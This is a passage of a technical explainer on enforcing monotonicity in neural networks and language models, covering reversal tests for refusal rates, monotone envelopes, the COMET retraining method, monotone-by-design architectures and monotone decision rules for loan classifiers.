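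Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a tester must also separate real reversals from chance. Fluri and colleagues asked each question several times and used the median. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) corrects for chance directly. Suppose a model refuses a request 10%, 30%, 20% and 50% of the time as the request becomes more serious. The refusal rate moves by a total of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, but its net rise is 0.4. The difference of 0.2 measures the reversals, since it would be zero if the rate never fell. The method compares this difference with what sampling noise alone would produce if the true rate were the same at every level. With 100 answers per level, noise would produce about 0.1, so the method counts the reversal. With 20 answers per level, noise would produce about 0.22, so the method treats the same percentages as monotone.

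Fixing one kind of inconsistency can leave others in place or make them worse. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, so that the two probabilities would add to 1. Strong violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but strong disagreements between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training may work better than prompting. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced such inconsistencies. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) builds monotonicity into the model's structure, on the grounds that describing a situation as more dangerous should never make the response more permissive.

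### Correcting the output

An engineer who cannot or does not want to retrain a network that violates monotonicity can correct each prediction instead. Sivaraman and colleagues do this with a monotone envelope. The upper envelope at x is the highest score that the network gives to x or to any input that is lower in the monotone features and otherwise the same. The lower envelope at x is the lowest score that the network gives to x or to any input that is higher in those features and otherwise the same.

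For the toy loan network, with a debt of 10,000 dollars and incomes up to 60,000 dollars, the corrected scores are:

| Income a | Network's score | Upper envelope | Lower envelope | Average of the envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both envelopes are monotone for any network. When an applicant's income rises, the upper envelope takes the maximum over the same incomes as before plus some new ones, so it can't fall. The lower envelope takes the minimum over fewer incomes, so it can't fall either.

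The solver needs only one copy of the network, because one input of the pair is fixed as the applicant whose score the bank wants. On the Auto MPG data, finding the worst pair in the whole domain took 48 minutes for one monotone input, while correcting a prediction added only a few seconds. The time grows with network size. The guarantee also depends on the solver finding the true maximum every time, so a system that stops the search early to answer faster may lose monotonicity.

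With several monotone inputs, the solver has to let them all vary together. Suppose a network with two inputs outputs 5 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the solver changed only one input at a time, it would raise the output at (1, 0) to 5 but leave the output at (1, 1) unchanged, because the network outputs 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The corrected output would then fall from 5 at (1, 0) to 0 at (1, 1). A joint search also compares (1, 1) with (0, 0), so it raises the output at (1, 1) to 5.

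Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope has the lower error on the training data. The engineer should also consider whether one kind of error is more dangerous. For a braking-distance estimator, the upper envelope is the cautious choice because it never shortens an estimate. With a cut-off of 2, a lender would approve every applicant in the table using the upper envelope and refuse them all using the lower one.

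The average of the two envelopes is also monotone. If the largest drop in the network's score is D, the envelopes are never more than D apart, and the original score lies between them, so the average changes no score by more than D/2. In the table, D is 2 and the largest change is 1. No monotone function can have a smaller largest change, because it has to differ from the original by at least D/2 at one end of the largest drop.

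The same correction works for a language model if the monotone input has only a few possible values. A bank could have the model score an applicant at each income band up to the applicant's own and use the highest score, without a solver. It would have to store the scores, because different scores on a later run could undo the correction.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

The envelope leaves the network unchanged, but Sivaraman and colleagues also retrain the network on its violations. For each training point, the solver finds up to two counterexamples, the lower input with the highest score and the higher input with the lowest score, if these violate monotonicity. The counterexamples have no true labels, so the method makes up labels for them. In regression, it labels the training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In the toy network,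 an applicant with an income of 50,000 dollars scores 2, and the two counterexamples are at 40,000 (score 3) and 60,000 (score 1). All three get the label 2, which flattens the peak. In classification, the counterexamples get the training point's own label.

The method recomputes the counterexamples for every batch of training data, so a bad label does not persist. On average, the method removed 62% of the counterexamples on the test data. It does not guarantee monotonicity, because training stops after a fixed number of rounds, whereas the loop of Liu and colleagues ends only when the network is proved monotonic. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore also apply the envelope to the retrained network, and they call the combination COMET.

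| Data set and monotone inputs | Original network | Envelope | Retraining | COMET | Min-max network | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement, horsepower (squared error) | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 | 10.14 | 13.34 |
| Boston house prices: crime rate (squared error) | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 | 25.89 | 12.06 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol (accuracy) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
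| High income: capital gain (accuracy) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 77% | 84% |

The envelope made almost no difference to accuracy, even on Auto MPG, where up to half of the data points had a counterexample. Retraining reduced the error on both regression tasks. However, the first three rows are averages over only three random splits of the data, and errors on the regression tasks typically varied by 2 or 3 between splits. Most of the differences between COMET and the original network could therefore be due to chance. The results are better evidence that the repair does little harm than that it improves predictions.

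### Networks that are monotone by design

An engineer who can train a new network may choose one that cannot violate total monotonicity. If every weight is non-negative and every activation function is non-decreasing, raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, and therefore cannot lower any of that layer's outputs. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the scores. In practice, the engineer trains unrestricted numbers and uses their absolute values or squares as the weights. If the score should fall as debt d rises, the network receives −d instead of d. An input that may affect the score in either direction can first pass through an ordinary network, which feeds its outputs to the constrained one.

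This guarantee can limit which functions the network can represent. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a network therefore cannot represent a score that rises and then levels off, such as min(x, 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. Any convex function differs from this score by at least 0.125 somewhere on that range.

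Sigmoid units avoid this restriction because they level off at both ends. But their slope is close to zero over most of their range, which slows training, and a network built from them has a maximum output. This maximum is a problem if the quantity the network predicts keeps growing beyond the training data.

Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in the 1990s, instead compute many linear functions with non-negative weights, divide them into groups, take the maximum within each group and then take the minimum of these maxima. The maximum or minimum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing, so the network is monotone. For example, min(x, 0.5) needs just two groups, one for x and one for the constant 0.5. With enough groups, such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box. But only one linear function determines the output for any given input, so each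 training example adjusts only that function. This may partly explain why min-max networks did worst on three of the four data sets in the table above.

Sartor and colleagues show that ReLU units are enough if the network also uses their mirror image, min(0, z), which rises up to zero and then stays flat. Alternating the two kinds of unit gives a network with non-negative weights that can approximate any monotone function with only four layers. An engineer can get the same effect with ordinary ReLU units by making all the weights negative or zero and using an even number of layers, because two reversals cancel. For example:

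min(x, 0.5) = 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − x)

Here both weights are −1, and the function levels off as required.

Networks with such restrictions are sensitive to their starting weights, so the version Sartor and colleagues recommend has none. Each layer splits its weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺·max(0, x) + W⁻·max(0, −x) + b.

When x rises, max(0, x) cannot fall and max(0, −x) cannot rise. Since W⁻ multiplies max(0, −x) by negative numbers, neither term can fall, whatever weights training produces.

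| Design | COMPAS, reoffending (accuracy) | Loan default (accuracy) | Auto MPG (squared error) | Heart disease (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

The new design had the best result on every data set, although its lead on the first two is tiny. On Auto MPG and heart disease, the figures for min-max and deep lattice networks are identical to those of Sivaraman and colleagues, so they probably come from that study rather than from new runs under the same conditions. Still, the comparison suggests that a modern monotone design can be easy to train without being less accurate than older ones.

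Newer work uses such designs for more than prediction. For example, the safety certificates of Alavi and colleagues rely on Max-Monotone Networks, a 2026 design that can also approximate any monotone function. A lender that uses a monotone design still needs the other checks. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* points out that such a design fixes the direction of each input's effect, but the model's error rates can still differ between groups.

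### Making the decision monotone by design

The scores of a classifier with non-negative weights never fall as its inputs increase, but its decisions can still change in the wrong direction. In the earlier network P, for example, the score for "refer" rose faster than the score for "approve" and overtook it.

Requiring every score to rise hardly restricts the decisions. Any margin m(x) whose slope is never below −c is the difference between two scores that never fall, m(x) + cx and cx. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build non-monotone functions this way, as the difference of two monotone networks. Running both networks at two opposite corners of a box then bounds the output over the whole box. For the same reason, a lender who wants to protect approvals achieves almost nothing by constraining the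 scores separately.

The simplest design that does protect the decision is a single monotone score with fixed cut-offs, as in the student grading example. For a lender, the cut-offs may differ between regions if the comparison keeps the region fixed, but they must not depend on income. The drawback is that every decision has to fit on one scale, so the network cannot, for instance, refer an applicant with excellent credit because something in the file looks odd, unless that also lowers the score.

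A more flexible design makes the margins monotone. To protect only "approve", the engineer sets its score to 0 for everyone. This doesn't limit the classifier's decisions, because argmax depends only on the differences between scores. For each other class j, a network that is monotone in income computes a margin mⱼ, and the classifier uses −mⱼ as that class's score. The margin of "approve" over class j is then mⱼ, which never falls as income rises, so an approved applicant stays approved after a raise, and the softmax probability of "approve" cannot fall. The order of the other classes' scores can still change, so a raise may move an applicant from "refuse" to "refer" or from "refer" to "refuse".

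If the classes have a ranking, the engineer can prevent that too by adding up the margins. For three classes, from lowest to highest, the scores are:

- refuse: 0
- refer: m₁
- approve: m₁ + m₂

The margins between neighbouring classes are m₁ and m₂. If both come from networks that are monotone in income, neither can fall as income rises, so the chosen class never drops in rank. In the special case of the design with cut-offs, m₁ and m₂ are the same score minus two different cut-offs. A video player with six bitrates would need five such margins, all monotone in the network speed and the amount of video in the buffer.

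A bank that has to keep its existing classifier can apply the envelope to the decision instead of the scores. It approves an applicant if the network approves her at her actual income or at some lower income, with her other details unchanged. A raise only adds to the incomes that are checked, so it can't turn an approval into a refusal. This rule may approve people whom the network correctly refused. For example, if the network wrongly approves an applicant with a very low income, the rule also approves everyone with a higher income and the same other details. The bank should therefore count how many decisions the correction changes before using it.
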